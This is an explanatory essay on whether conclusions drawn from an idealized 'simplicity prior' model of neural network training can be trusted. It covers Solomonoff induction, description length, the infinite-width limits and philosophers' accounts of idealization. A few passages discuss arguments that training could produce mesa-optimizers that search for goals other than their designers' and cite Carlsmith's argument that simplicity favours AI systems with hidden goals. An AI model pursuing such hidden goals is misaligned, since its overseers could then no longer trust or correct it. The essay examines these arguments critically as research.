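# Scientific idealization and when to trust conclusions from idealized models of neural network training

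## Training described as a draw from a simplicity prior

An idealization is a false assumption that a scientist deliberately puts into a model, either to simplify it or to isolate what matters. Physicists model blocks sliding down frictionless planes and derive the gas laws from molecules that take up no room and do not attract one another. No such plane or gas exists, yet much of what physicists conclude from them is right. People who try to predict what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will learn also use an idealization. They describe training as a random draw from all the computer programs that fit the training data, with shorter programs more likely to be drawn. Real training does not work this way, and the people who use the description know it. Whether its conclusions still hold is a question about idealization, which philosophers of science have studied for decades, mostly with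 examples from physics, biology and economics.

### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It represents an input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the opening words of a sentence, as numbers and passes them through a series of layers that multiply and add them according to the weights. The output is a label for the photograph, or a probability for each word that might come next. Each choice of weights determines one function from inputs to outputs, and training is a search for a choice whose function does well on a collection of examples.

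Engineers define "well" by choosing a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones. The search usually starts from random weights. The training software runs the network on a small batch of examples and calculates, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. It then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the step with a fresh batch thousands or millions of times. This method is called stochastic gradient descent, "stochastic" because the batches are chosen at random. The search is local, in that each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, and it never compares two finished programs to keep the better one.

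Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) note in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* that many networks have far more weights than training examples, and that gradient descent routinely brings them to zero or nearly zero error on those examples. Many different weight settings fit the examples equally well. A contributor to *Why neural networks generalise*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, compares the best settings to a ridge rather than a peak, so it matters where on the ridge training ends up.

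The prior matters because functions that agree on the training data can disagree everywhere else. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a small example in which the inputs and outputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 18. A learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and must predict where 0 goes. Most people would answer 0, on the rule that the output equals the input. But taking the remainder of x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 after division by 19 also sends 4, 8 and 11 to themselves, and it sends 0 to 9. Each of the 16 unseen inputs could have any of 19 outputs, so 19^16 functions, about 288 quintillion, fit the three observations. They split evenly over the possible outputs for 0, with about 15 quintillion functions giving each one.

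The numbers are at least as large for a task that researchers actually give to networks. Mingard and colleagues train a network on functions with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. There are 128 possible inputs. If the network sees the right answers for 64 of them, 2^64 functions fit those answers, one for each way of answering the other 64.

A single training run sometimes passes through two functions that fit the training data, one after the other. Zach Furman's essay *Deep learning as program synthesis* (2026) recounts a well-known experiment in which researchers trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. The network soon got every training pair right but did no better than chance on the held-back pairs, presumably because its weights held something like a lookup table.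 Much later, when the training loss was already near its minimum, it began to get the held-back pairs right too. Researchers found a trigonometric procedure inside the network that treats numbers as positions on a circle and adds their angles. The lookup table and the procedure fit the training data equally well, so something other than the data favoured the procedure.

### Priors and description length

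A learning method's inductive bias is whatever leads it to choose one function over others that fit the training data equally well. Bayesian statistics can express this bias as a prior, which assigns a probability to every function before any data are seen. If the data contain no errors, the statistician gets the posterior by ruling out the functions that disagree with the data and scaling up the probabilities of the rest until they sum to one. These probabilities keep the same ratios they had in the prior, so any preference among the remaining functions comes from the prior.

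If the prior gives every function the same probability, the learner can't generalize from what it has seen. In the example with 19 numbers, the 288 quintillion functions that fit the three known facts are equally probable, so each possible output for 0 still has probability 1/19, as it did before the learner saw any data. Mingard and colleagues ran such a learner on their yes-or-no task, and it did no better than chance on the unseen inputs.

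Ebtekar and colleagues argue that experience with earlier problems cannot supply the missing bias, which must therefore come from somewhere other than the data. Guessing the next problem from earlier ones is itself a learning problem, so the same counting argument applies to it. They imagine an infinite population of creatures. Each creature is born with one fixed function and dies the first day it gives a wrong answer. If the population starts with all functions in equal proportion, the creatures that survive three days of tests do no better than chance on the fourth.

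A simplicity prior gives simpler functions more weight. The usual measure of simplicity in this literature is description length, also called Kolmogorov complexity and written K(f), which is the number of bits in the shortest program that computes the function f in a fixed programming language. For example, "return the input" is a short program in any ordinary language. A patternless function from 19 numbers to 19 numbers usually has no description much shorter than the list of its outputs, which takes about 81 bits.

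Switching between two given languages changes the description length of any function by at most a fixed number of bits, a result called the invariance theorem. Any program in language A will run in language B if it is preceded by an interpreter for A written in B. If that interpreter is c bits long, then K_B(f) ≤ K_A(f) + c for every function f, and the same argument works in the other direction with another constant. A fixed number of bits hardly matters for very long strings of data, but it can matter a great deal for one particular object. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, warns against treating the constant as harmless, because someone who picks the two languages after seeing the object can make the difference as large as they like.

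In 1964 Ray Solomonoff built a complete method of prediction on the preference for short programs, and Leonid Levin later made it rigorous. Solomonoff induction takes every program that might be generating a sequence of data and gives it a weight that halves with each additional bit of length. These weights match the probability of producing each program by flipping a coin for every bit, which is 2^(−10) for a given 10-bit program. As data come in, programs that predicted them badly lose weight, and the forecast for the next item is the weighted average over all the programs. If another predictor has a starting weight of 2^(−100), the total loss of Solomonoff induction, in bits, exceeds that predictor's by at most 100, however long the sequence runs. Nobody can run the method, because it has to include every program and no general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever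 produce its next output.

Ebtekar and colleagues accept this and treat Solomonoff induction as an idealization of learning with unlimited computation, one that may roughly describe advanced AI systems. Sterkenburg is sceptical because, for any predictor that a computer can run, one can construct a language in which that predictor counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction. The statement that neural networks approximate it therefore has little content by itself. Ebtekar and colleagues agree with the underlying point, writing that any prior amounts to a preference for simplicity in some language. They try to settle the choice of language by giving the learner all the background information its builders have, including their languages. That may be a good answer for an ideal learner, but it does not settle which language, if any, describes the bias of a particular network.

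### The idealized model

The description of training as a draw from a simplicity prior fits in one line:

P(f | data) ∝ 2^(−K(f)) if f fits the training data, and P(f | data) = 0 if it does not.

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing each weight by the sum of the weights of all the functions that fit gives a probability. In this model, training draws a single function and keeps it, as an actual training run ends with a single network, whereas Solomonoff induction averages over programs to make a forecast.

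Suppose that exactly three functions fit the data, with description lengths of 10, 12 and 20 bits. Their weights are 2^(−10), 2^(−12) and 2^(−20), in the ratio 1,024 to 256 to 1. Dividing each term of the ratio by their sum, 1,281, gives the 10-bit function a probability of 79.9%, the 12-bit function 20.0%, and the 20-bit function 0.08%. Two extra bits reduce a function's probability by a factor of four, and ten extra bits by a factor of about a thousand.

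The same example shows how the choice of language can affect program length. Let A be the language used for those numbers. In a second language, B, the one-bit program 1 stands for the function that needed 20 bits in A, and every other program is a 0 followed by a program in A. B can express everything that A can, and the length of a function's shortest program never differs by more than 19 bits between the two languages, as the invariance theorem requires.

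| Function | Length in A | Probability with A | Length in B | Probability with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 10 bits | 79.9% | 11 bits | 0.10% |
| f₂ | 12 bits | 20.0% | 13 bits | 0.02% |
| f₃ | 20 bits | 0.08% | 1 bit | 99.88% |

B is contrived, and nobody would propose it as a description of a neural network. But the formula can't be used to predict anything until someone chooses a language, and changing the language can erase or reverse a difference of a few bits between two candidate functions.

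A second complication is that complicated functions far outnumber simple ones. Mingard and colleagues point out that the number of functions with description length K grows roughly as 2^K, which cancels the weight of 2^(−K) that each of them has. If 1,024 different 20-bit functions had fitted the data in the example instead of one, the group and the 10-bit function would each have had 44.4% of the probability. The simplest fitting function is always the most probable single function, but training may still be more likely to find one of the others.

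With enough data, a function drawn from a simplicity prior and conditioned on fitting the training labels is usually simple, as a rough count shows. In the task with 128 inputs, a function unrelated to the right answers matches 64 training labels with probability 2^(−64). Before the data arrive, the functions of any one length have a total weight of about 1. Afterwards, those that fit have a total weight of about 2^(−64), or about 2^(−57) for all lengths up to 128 bits together. A 30-bit function that fits the data still has its full weight of 2^(−30), more than a hundred million times as much. With only 20 labels, the complicated functions together far outweigh the simple one. The count relies on the crude assumption that complicated functions behave like coin flips on the training inputs. Under that assumption, the simple function dominates only if the training data contain clearly more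 bits than it takes to describe that function.

So far the model does not include weights. *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) connects the model to weights through the map from each setting of the weights to the function it produces. Many settings produce the same function, and some functions have vastly more settings than others. A function's prior probability P(f) is the frequency with which it appears when weights are repeatedly drawn at random, and the posterior is again this prior restricted to the functions that fit the training set. The sum in the denominator is the probability that a network with random weights fits the whole training set, as Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) observe in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, the preprint of their later paper.

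The formula also requires two conditions to hold. First, the prior that random weights induce must fall off with description length in roughly the way 2^(−K(f)) does, and whether it does so in networks has to be tested by experiment. Second, gradient descent must arrive at each function about as often as random drawing would, even though it draws weights at random only at initialization. Valle Pérez and colleagues openly state the second condition as an informal assumption that gradient descent samples the weight settings with zero training error "close to uniformly".

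Furman reports that ideas like this picture of training are widespread among researchers at the leading AI companies. The essay opens with an exchange in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asks why unsupervised learning works. Dan Selsam replies "Compression" and calls Solomonoff induction the ideal intelligence. Furman is sympathetic, but also writes that gradient descent on continuous weights is nothing like a search through a list of programs. The hope is that the two procedures still produce similar results.

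### From the model to a conclusion about AI

Arguments from the model tend to have the same form: the simplest program that fits the training data has some property, and the model makes simple programs probable, so the trained network probably has that property. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) gives an example in which a network has to output a path through a maze, and there is only one maze in training. One program that succeeds lists every turn. Another searches for a path through whatever maze it receives. A long, complicated maze requires a long list, but the search program stays the same size.

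Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the maze has 1,000 junctions with two ways out of each, and that the correct turns follow no pattern. The list then takes about 1,000 bits. If the search method takes 300 bits, the formula makes it 2^700 times as probable as the list. A plausible change of language could close the ten-bit gap in the earlier example, but not a gap this large. One would conclude that training on a single maze may well produce a network that can solve all mazes by searching among possible actions for ones that reach a goal. Hubinger and colleagues call a learned program that performs such a search a mesa-optimizer, and they worry that it might search for something other than what its designers wanted.

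They limit the argument to training methods that select for short programs, and say it is less clear how strongly realistic methods favour such a search. They also expect a preference for fast programs to work against search, since looking up a stored turn takes less time than searching. The arithmetic in the maze example can be correct and the conclusion still wrong about networks if gradient descent favours speed, or whatever lies closest to the starting weights, rather than brevity. Carlsmith's *Simplicity arguments for scheming* examines an argument of the same form with more at stake, that simplicity favours AI systems with hidden goals.

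The simplicity prior is a false model of training, but that alone doesn't refute these arguments, since physicists draw sound conclusions from false models such as the frictionless plane. Their success doesn't by itself justify relying on the simplicity prior, because physicists also know a good deal about where their models fail. For example, they don't use the frictionless plane to calculate how far a car will skid. Knowledge of where the simplicity prior fails is still incomplete, so we can't always tell when to trust its conclusions about trained networks.

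## Stating the conclusion and sorting the false assumptions

Whether a false assumption does harm depends on the conclusion someone draws from it. Physicists can derive the pressure of a thin gas by assuming that its molecules never collide with one another. They do collide, but this hardly changes the pressure. The same assumption gives a badly wrong answer for how long the smell of perfume takes to cross a room. Molecules travel at several hundred metres per second, so without collisions the smell would arrive almost at once. In still air it takes far longer, because collisions keep knocking the molecules off course.

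The same is true of the simplicity prior. In the maze example, the formula made a 300-bit search program 2^700 times as probable as a list of turns. Suppose that gradient descent changes the odds between programs by a factor of up to 2^50 compared with random drawing. The search program is still at least 2^650 times as probable as the list. Now suppose that two search programs fit the training maze. One takes 310 bits and looks for the exit. The other takes 300 bits and looks for the brightest square, which happens to be the exit in that maze. The formula makes the second about a thousand times as probable as the first, and a distortion of 2^50 could easily reverse that. The same false assumption is therefore harmless for a conclusion about whether the program searches or memorizes, but may invalidate a conclusion about what it searches for.

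An assessment has to start by stating which property the conclusion attributes to which networks, and with what probability. The property needs to be stated carefully because the formula assigns probabilities to functions, which only relate inputs to outputs. A program that searches and a program that looks up its answer in a gigantic table of mazes can compute the same function, so the formula doesn't distinguish between them. A conclusion about how a network behaves in new mazes follows fairly directly from the formula, but concluding that the network searches internally also requires a reason to think that its computation resembles the shortest program for the job.

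The kind of network matters because evidence from one kind may not carry over to another. A result about small networks with seven yes-or-no inputs is some evidence about a large language model, but how much is debatable. Showing that a short program is more likely than a longer one doesn't show that the short program is likely, because there are so many longer programs.

"Training makes networks goal-directed" meets none of these requirements. A better version, which an experiment could disprove, would be: "If engineers train transformers by gradient descent on one long maze, starting from ordinary random weights and continuing until the transformers make no errors, more than half of them will also solve mazes they have never seen."

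### Where the model departs from real training

Arguments from the simplicity prior depend mainly on six assumptions. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026), a survey by fourteen theorists, contains much of the evidence on how real training differs from these assumptions.

The most obvious false assumption is that random sampling replaces gradient descent. The formula omits step size and batch size, both of which engineers choose. Simon and colleagues report that such choices change the path training follows, which in turn affects how well the finished network generalizes and how far it can be compressed.

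The model also assumes that training fits the data perfectly, which is false for language models because the opening of a sentence rarely determines the next word. Their loss falls smoothly as engineers add data, computation and weights.

A third assumption is that width or computation is unlimited. Width is the number of units in each layer of a network, and theorists often let it go to infinity because this makes the mathematics easier, but engineers train networks whose width is far smaller than the number of training examples. "Infinite width" also covers more than one idealization. Dividing the network's output by the square root of the width as the width grows keeps the internal features frozen during training, while dividing by the width itself lets them adapt to the data. Using description length assumes unlimited computation, because it measures a program's size in bits without regard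 to its running time, whereas a transformer of fixed depth can do only a fixed amount of work before it produces each word.

Fourth, description length stands in for the network's own bias. Most researchers believe that networks are biased towards simple functions, but nobody has established whether the relevant measure of simplicity is description length, circuit size, the overall size of the weights, or something else. Simon and colleagues list this among the field's open problems.

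The fifth assumption is that training uses one fixed dataset and one loss. Developers usually train current language models first to predict text, then on examples of good answers, and then by reinforcement learning, in which the training software rewards the network's successful attempts. In that last stage, the network's own behaviour determines which examples it learns from.

The sixth usually enters when someone applies the formula to an AI system and treats the learned program as a set of separate parts, such as knowledge and a goal. It is tempting to add up the lengths of the parts. The correct rule, up to a small correction, is

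K(knowledge, goal) ≈ K(goal) + K(knowledge | goal) ≈ K(knowledge) + K(goal | knowledge),

where K(goal | knowledge) is the length of the shortest program that produces the goal when it can consult the knowledge for free. A goal that takes 500 bits to describe from scratch might take 10 if the knowledge already contains a description to point to. And a real network need not have a boundary between the two at all. Researchers who study the insides of networks often assume that functions sit in particular places and that large computations are built from smaller modules. Simon and colleagues want a theory of training to make these assumptions explicit and to challenge them where necessary.

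### Weisberg's three kinds of idealization

In *Three Kinds of Idealization*, Weisberg (2007) classifies idealizations by why scientists make them and what they ultimately hope to represent. In *Hypothetical Pattern Idealization and Explanatory Models*, Rohwer and Rice (2013) describe this scheme in detail before arguing that it is incomplete.

Galilean idealization means simplifying now and correcting later. Galileo wanted to know how bodies fall when nothing resists them. He had no vacuum, so he studied the system with the least resistance he could find and assumed that bodies would fall in about the same way in a vacuum. Scientists can now make a vacuum and drop the assumption. The justification for such a simplification is practical, and it no longer holds once better mathematics or faster computers make the simplification unnecessary.

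For Weisberg, the final aim of Galilean idealization is a complete representation of the system. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, object that nobody could check a model against that standard, because scientists only have other models to compare it with. They still see a point in checking, because some idealizations, such as Einstein's static universe, turned out to be mistakes. They think it is enough to compare the model with a less idealized one and say under what conditions the two agree. This is a weaker version of a procedure that goes back to the philosopher Ernan McMullin.

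The assumption of perfect fit is a clear case of this kind, because the correction is easy to write down. Let L(f) be the loss of a function f on the training data, measured in bits. The corrected weight is 2^(−K(f)−L(f)) instead of 2^(−K(f)). A 100-bit program with 40 bits of loss now has about a million times the weight of a 160-bit program with no loss, whereas the original formula ruled out the first program. If a conclusion still holds after this change, it does not depend on the assumption of perfect fit.

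The assumption of a single dataset also looks Galilean, since one can imagine adding the later stages of training one after another. Reinforcement learning is harder to add because it has no finished dataset to condition on, so the correction needs a different formula rather than just an extra term. Simon and colleagues leave open whether theorists' solvable models can be usefully applied to reinforcement learning.

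Minimalist idealization keeps only the core causes of whatever the scientist wants to explain. A standard example is the derivation of Boyle's law that leaves out collisions between molecules. The law says that halving the volume of a gas doubles its pressure if the temperature stays the same. Including collisions would not change the prediction for a gas at low pressure. Physicists know how to include them but leave them out because the simpler derivation shows what the pressure depends on. To justify such an omission, scientists must show that the missing factor makes no difference to the outcome, an idea that the philosopher Michael Strevens has worked out in detail.

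Multiple-models idealization means building several models that contradict one another and using them for different purposes. Rohwer and Rice repeat Weisberg's example of the US National Weather Service, which forecasts with three incompatible models because it has found that this gives the most accurate predictions. Scientists generally use several models because the qualities they want in a model conflict. A more precise model, for example, usually covers fewer cases. The practice is sound as long as each model has a stated purpose and some record of serving it well, which forecasters can get by checking their predictions against the weather every day.

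Description length could be one model of this sort among several, alongside circuit size and the size of the weights. A theorist might use description length to reason about what an ideal learner would do and the size of the weights to predict a particular network. But people who argue about the goals of future AI systems can't check which measure did best, as forecasters can the next morning, so they may pick the one that gives the answer they expected. Description length could also be a minimalist idealization, if it captures the main cause of the bias and the other measures only add detail. Fink (2026), in *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor*, gives this some support by proving that, in one kind of layered machine, the distribution of outputs approaches the one that goes with description length as the number of layers grows. With still more layers, the distribution collapses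 onto the two outcomes "true" and "false", so even there the match depends on the depth.

### Disputes over the sorting

People disagree most about the assumption of random sampling. Its defenders treat it as minimalist. Mingard and colleagues predict what networks trained by gradient descent will learn on yes-or-no tasks from the architecture's prior and the data alone, which suggests that the details of the search make little difference there. Critics treat the assumption as Galilean at best, a stopgap until someone puts gradient descent back. The effects of step size and batch size on generalization and compressibility support the critics. These findings are compatible, because a factor can be irrelevant to which yes-or-no function a small network learns and still affect how compressible a large one is, so the assumption may be minimalist for one conclusion and Galilean for another.

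Infinite width is similar. Simon and colleagues use the name "Discretization Hypothesis" for a belief many theorists share, that a finite network is a rough version of an infinite one and extra width mostly reduces the error, much as a finer grid reduces the error in a simulation of airflow. That would make infinite width a Galilean idealization, with corrections that shrink as networks grow. The hypothesis would be false if finite size turned out to bring some general benefit that engineers could get in no other way. For some purposes width hardly matters, and the idealization looks minimalist. For example, with a suitable scaling of the weights and step sizes, the best step size for a narrow transformer is nearly the best for a wide one. But if the number of weights goes to infinity while the dataset stays fixed, the network can fit its data perfectly, and the model loses the smooth improvement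 with size that real networks show.

Assuming unlimited computation can also be harmless for conclusions about what a learner cannot do, but less reliable for conclusions about what it will do. The book chapter *Idealization* gives the example of Sadi Carnot, who founded the theory of heat engines by studying a perfectly reversible engine that nobody can build. Some of his conclusions hold even more strongly for real engines. If a perfect engine cannot exceed a certain efficiency, a leaky one can't either. The chapter also warns that some claims true of an ideal limit are false in reality. By analogy, if a learner with unlimited computation could not tell two goals apart from the training data, a real network with the same data and the same prior couldn't either. But if the ideal learner finds a short but very slow program, we learn much less about what a real network will find.

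The assumption that a network keeps knowledge and goals in separate parts fits the scheme badly, because the people who make it may not regard it as false. It may be true of some networks. For those networks it isn't an idealization, and researchers can justify it by looking inside the network to see whether one part can change while the other stays the same.

Rohwer and Rice object to the sorting itself, arguing that some models belong to none of Weisberg's kinds. Their example is the Hawk-Dove game, which biologists devised to explain why animals of the same species often hold back in fights. Hawks fight until they win or get hurt, while Doves put on a display and retreat if the opponent attacks. Let V be the value of the prize and C the harm from an injury, with C larger than V. Two Hawks get ½(V − C) each on average, a Hawk that meets a Dove gets V while the Dove gets nothing, and two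 Doves get V/2 each on average. Hawks and Doves do equally well when Hawks make up a fraction V/C of the population. If C is three times V, the population settles at one third Hawks and two thirds Doves.

The game assumes an infinite population, asexual reproduction and random pairing, among other things. Rohwer and Rice argue that it doesn't accurately describe the causes at work in any real population. Biologists use it to show that selection acting on individuals could produce restraint, which many had thought required selection between groups. Some arguments from the simplicity prior may also be best read as showing what is possible. The maze example shows how training on a single maze could produce a general search. The formula needs little defense if the example is only meant to show that this could happen, but a claim that such a search is likely would need much more support.

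Rice (2019), in *Models Don't Decompose That Way*, objects more broadly that many of the best scientific models can't be divided into accurate and inaccurate parts. If so, sorting assumptions one by one will miss how they depend on each other. The simplicity prior gives some reason to worry about this. Infinitely wide networks have especially simple Bayesian statistics, which resemble the behaviour of trained networks whose features stay frozen. Defending random sampling by this resemblance therefore also assumes infinite width, and the less realistic version of it. The practical answer is to sort the assumptions separately but relax them together where one supports another.

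| Assumption | Kind | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling replaces gradient descent | Minimalist or Galilean, depending on the conclusion | Evidence that the training method makes no difference to the property in question |
| Training fits the data perfectly | Galilean | A formula that allows errors gives about the same answer |
| Width or computation is unlimited | Usually Galilean; minimalist for some questions | Networks of realistic size already come close to the limit, and running time doesn't affect the answer |
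| Description length stands in for the network's bias | Minimalist, or one of multiple models | The measured bias follows description length, or rival measures give the same answer |
| One fixed dataset and loss | Galilean | The conclusion survives when later stages of training are added |
| The program splits into parts | May be true; otherwise minimalist | Researchers can change one part inside a network without changing the other |

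### Solvable settings and the transfer gap

Simon and colleagues defend idealized models. They point out that physicists built their intuition on systems simple enough to solve exactly, such as the hydrogen atom, and they expect a theory of training to develop in the same way. One of their main examples is the deep linear network, which has the nonlinear steps removed. Stacking linear layers changes how the network learns, although a single linear layer could compute the same functions.

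A network with one weight per layer shows why. With two layers the output is a·b·x, and training has to bring the product u = ab up to some target strength s. Under gradient descent with very small steps, each weight changes at a rate proportional to the other. If both start from the same small positive value, the product follows

du/dt = 2u(s − u).

While u is small, it grows slowly, at a rate that depends on s. Starting from u = 0.001, a component with s = 2 gets halfway to its target at about t = 1.9, and a component with s = 1 at about t = 3.5. In a single-layer network, the equation is dw/dt = s − w, and both components would get halfway at t = 0.7. The deep network therefore learns the strongest patterns in the data first. Simon and colleagues report that nonlinear networks often behave similarly, learning simpler functions before complicated ones. This model leaves out almost everything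 that makes networks useful, but it keeps the step-by-step movement from the starting weights that the simplicity prior omits.

Simon and colleagues address the complaint that such toy models are very different from a large language model. They reply that a full theory will take considerable time, and that "local theories" of particular parts are already useful. Their best example is the rule that lets engineers find a good step size on a small network and reuse it on a large one.

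Others are less impressed. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, describes a "transfer gap" in which theorems about idealized limits rarely imply what anyone should observe in a real model, so experiments can't refute them. *Quick paper review*, a response to Simon and colleagues on LessWrong, grants them the step-size rule but adds that engineers could have found it by experiment or with simpler toy models. According to the review, the theory has otherwise mostly explained known facts, and it doesn't address which algorithm any particular network has learned. In the discussion of the Alignment Forum post *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, one participant complains that theorists have lowered their ambitions so far that the result is no longer interesting.

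The objection about particular networks is the most serious one for conclusions about what AI systems want. Simon and colleagues compare their theory to physics and the study of a model's goals to psychology, with a level of explanation in between. A theory could predict a network's average loss to several decimal places and still provide no information about its goals.

Diaz-Rodriguez proposes deriving a "signature" from every idealized result, a pattern that should appear in real networks if the idea is right, and then designing an experiment to look for it. This has worked at least once. The theory of infinitely wide networks with frozen features predicts that a real network's early training should closely follow a linear approximation, and that the match should improve with width and fade as the features begin to change. Researchers tested this on image classifiers and found the predicted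 match early in training. Diaz-Rodriguez acknowledges that people may unconsciously tune such experiments to confirm an explanation they favour, and proposes including controls, which are changes that should have no effect if the idea is right.

Researchers could test the simplicity prior in the same way. In the maze example, the list of turns becomes longer than the 300-bit search program once the maze has more than 300 junctions. If the formula describes training, networks trained on short mazes should mostly memorize, and those trained on mazes with well over 300 junctions should mostly solve new ones. Nobody knows how long the search program is when a network implements it, so the figure of 300 means little, but there should be a threshold somewhere. As a control, researchers could vary step size and batch size. Neither appears in the formula, so changing them shouldn't move the threshold.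 If it does move, random sampling is not a harmless assumption for this conclusion.

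## Checking whether a limit describes real networks

Nobody can train an infinitely wide network or run a learner with unlimited computation. Theorists work out what happens as the width or the computation grows, and apply the answer to systems of ordinary size. This often works, but simple geometry shows how it can fail even when the real system is very large.

### Limit properties and limit systems

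Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, distinguishes approximation from idealization, which scientists often conflate. An approximation is an inexact description of the real system. An idealization, in Norton's narrower use of the word, is a second system, real or imaginary, some of whose properties describe the first one inexactly. For example, a stone falling through thin air has speed (g/k)(1 − e^(−kt)) after t seconds, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and k measures friction. Early in the fall, if k is small, this speed is close to gt. Using gt for the stone in air is an approximation, while imagining a stone falling in a vacuum, where the speed is exactly gt, introduces an idealization. With g at 9.8 metres per second squared and k at 0.1 per second, the speed after one second is 9.3 metres per second in air and 9.8 in a vacuum.

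Introducing the second system does no harm here, but it fails for a colony of bacteria. If the colony keeps doubling, an exponential formula describes its size only approximately, because the number of bacteria is always whole. The relative error shrinks as the colony grows, but for an infinite colony the formula reduces to "infinity equals infinity", which predicts nothing.

A limit property is the value that a quantity approaches as something grows without bound. A limit system is the infinite object, if there is one, and it may or may not have that value. Norton gives the example of a capsule made by cutting a sphere of radius 1 in half and inserting a cylinder of length a. Its surface area is 2πa + 4π and its volume is πa + 4π/3, so the ratio of area to volume approaches 2 as a grows. An infinitely long cylinder of radius 1 also has a ratio of 2, so it is a good stand-in for a very long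 capsule.

Stretching the sphere evenly in one direction turns it into a long, thin ellipsoid. Near the middle, its surface approaches that of the same infinite cylinder. But its ratio of surface area to volume approaches 3π/4, about 2.36, because the ellipsoid tapers along its whole length however long it gets. The area of a long, thin shape is close to 2π times its average radius times its length, and its volume is π times its average squared radius times its length. For the ellipsoid, these averages are π/4 and 2/3, so the ratio approaches 2 × (π/4) ÷ (2/3) = 3π/4. Using the infinite cylinder instead gives an answer about 15% too low, and making the ellipsoid longer doesn't reduce the error.

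The ratio of a sphere's surface area to its volume is 3/r, which approaches 0 as the radius r grows. There is no infinite sphere that could have a ratio of 0, because every point of a sphere lies at a finite distance from its centre.

| Shape | Ratio at a large finite size | Ratio approached | Ratio of the infinite shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capsule | 2.07 (ten times as long as wide) | 2 | 2 |
| Ellipsoid | 2.37 (ten times as long as wide) | 2.36 | 2 |
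| Sphere | 0.30 (radius 10) | 0 | No such shape |

Physics has similar cases. A finite chain of masses joined by springs stays at rest if nothing disturbs it, but the equations for an infinite chain allow it to start moving by itself. Physicists add conditions to infinite systems to exclude such behaviour. Norton concludes that facts about finite systems take priority, because physicists adjust the infinite system when the two conflict. The infinite system is also unnecessary, because checking that it is a good stand-in requires already knowing the limit property, which describes the large finite systems by itself. Norton adds that people who study thermal and statistical physics often mistake approximations of very large finite systems for idealizations with infinitely many parts.

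An approximation can therefore be useful even when no limit system exists. Fletcher (2018) argues in *Minimal Approximations and Norton's Dome* that approximations with no consistent infinite model could have the same advantages that philosophers see in minimal models. For example, a large sphere's ratio of surface area to volume is close to 0, whether or not an infinite sphere makes sense.

### Infinitely wide networks

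A network with one hidden layer of N units computes

f(x) = N^(−γ) · Σ aᵢ φ(wᵢ·x),

where wᵢ holds the weights going into unit i, aᵢ is the weight coming out of it, and φ is the nonlinear step. The exponent γ sets how strongly the output shrinks as the network widens.

If γ is 1/2 and the weights are random, the output is a sum of N independent random terms divided by √N, and by the central limit theorem it approaches a bell curve as N grows. The outputs at several inputs approach a joint bell curve, and statisticians call this limit a Gaussian process. If the average output is zero, the process is completely described by a kernel, which lists how strongly the outputs at any two inputs vary together. For example, suppose the outputs at two inputs have equal spread and a correlation of 0.8. If the network has to output exactly 1 at the first input, its expected output at the second is 0.8.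 The architecture and the distribution of the weights fix this correlation, so the network can't learn from data that the two inputs are more or less alike.

Gradient descent with the same scaling leads to a second limit. The effect of a change in an output weight is divided by √N, so the output can change by about 1 if each of the N weights moves by about 1/√N, because N × (1/√N) × (1/√N) = 1. At a width of 10,000, each weight moves by about 0.01. In the limit, the features (the quantities the hidden units compute) keep their initial values, but the output still changes enough to fit the data. The network behaves like linear regression on fixed features. Its kernel, the neural tangent kernel, measures how much a small training step on one input changes the output at another.

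When γ is 1, the effect of each change is divided by N instead. The weights have to move by about 1 however wide the network is, so the features change during training. In this mean-field limit, theorists track how training changes a probability distribution over units, rather than following single units.

Yang and Hu, in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020), sorted a large family of scalings into those that learn features and those that end up with a fixed kernel. They called the lack of feature learning a "fatal weakness" of the neural tangent kernel as a model of real networks. The usual way of setting up a network has the same weakness at infinite width. An argument based on the infinite-width limit is therefore incomplete without a specified scaling.

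You can't tell which limit a finite network resembles from its width alone. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate a network with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its units' weights grew and lined up with those of the three target units. When they multiplied it by 30, the weights barely moved, although the loss still fell.

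In *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning* (2025), Göring, Nam and colleagues compared the infinite-width Gaussian-process limit with networks 512 units wide. The task was sparse parity, in which the answer depends only on whether an odd or even number of a few relevant inputs are switched on. The trained networks learned nothing about the target function until the dataset reached a critical size, and then their test error fell quickly. The limit predicts only gradual improvement. The researchers trained the networks with a noisy form of gradient descent that approximately samples from the Bayesian posterior, so the mismatch comes mainly from taking the width to infinity, not from replacing gradient descent with sampling.

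A limit that correctly describes random networks can be wrong about networks that fit data, as Papagiannouli, Trevisan and Zito (2026) explain in *Beyond NNGP*. The probability that a random network of width n produces an unusual set of outputs h falls roughly as e^(−n·I(h)), where I(h) measures how unusual they are. If I(h) is 0.05, the probability is about 0.7% at width 100 and about 2 × 10^(−22) at width 1,000. The Gaussian process describes the typical outputs, but fitting the training data may require unusual ones. Papagiannouli and colleagues multiply the training loss by the width, so that the influence of the data increases as unusual outputs become rarer. They prove that the posterior then favours a different kernel from the Gaussian process's, unless all the training labels are zero. Without this scaling, the standard limit applies and the kernel stays fixed. They also drew ten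 million random networks at each of four widths from 32 to 256, and the frequencies of unusual outputs came closer to the formula as width increased.

Sampling random weights to study a network's prior shows what typical random networks do, but the posterior may consist of networks so rare that no feasible number of samples would include one.

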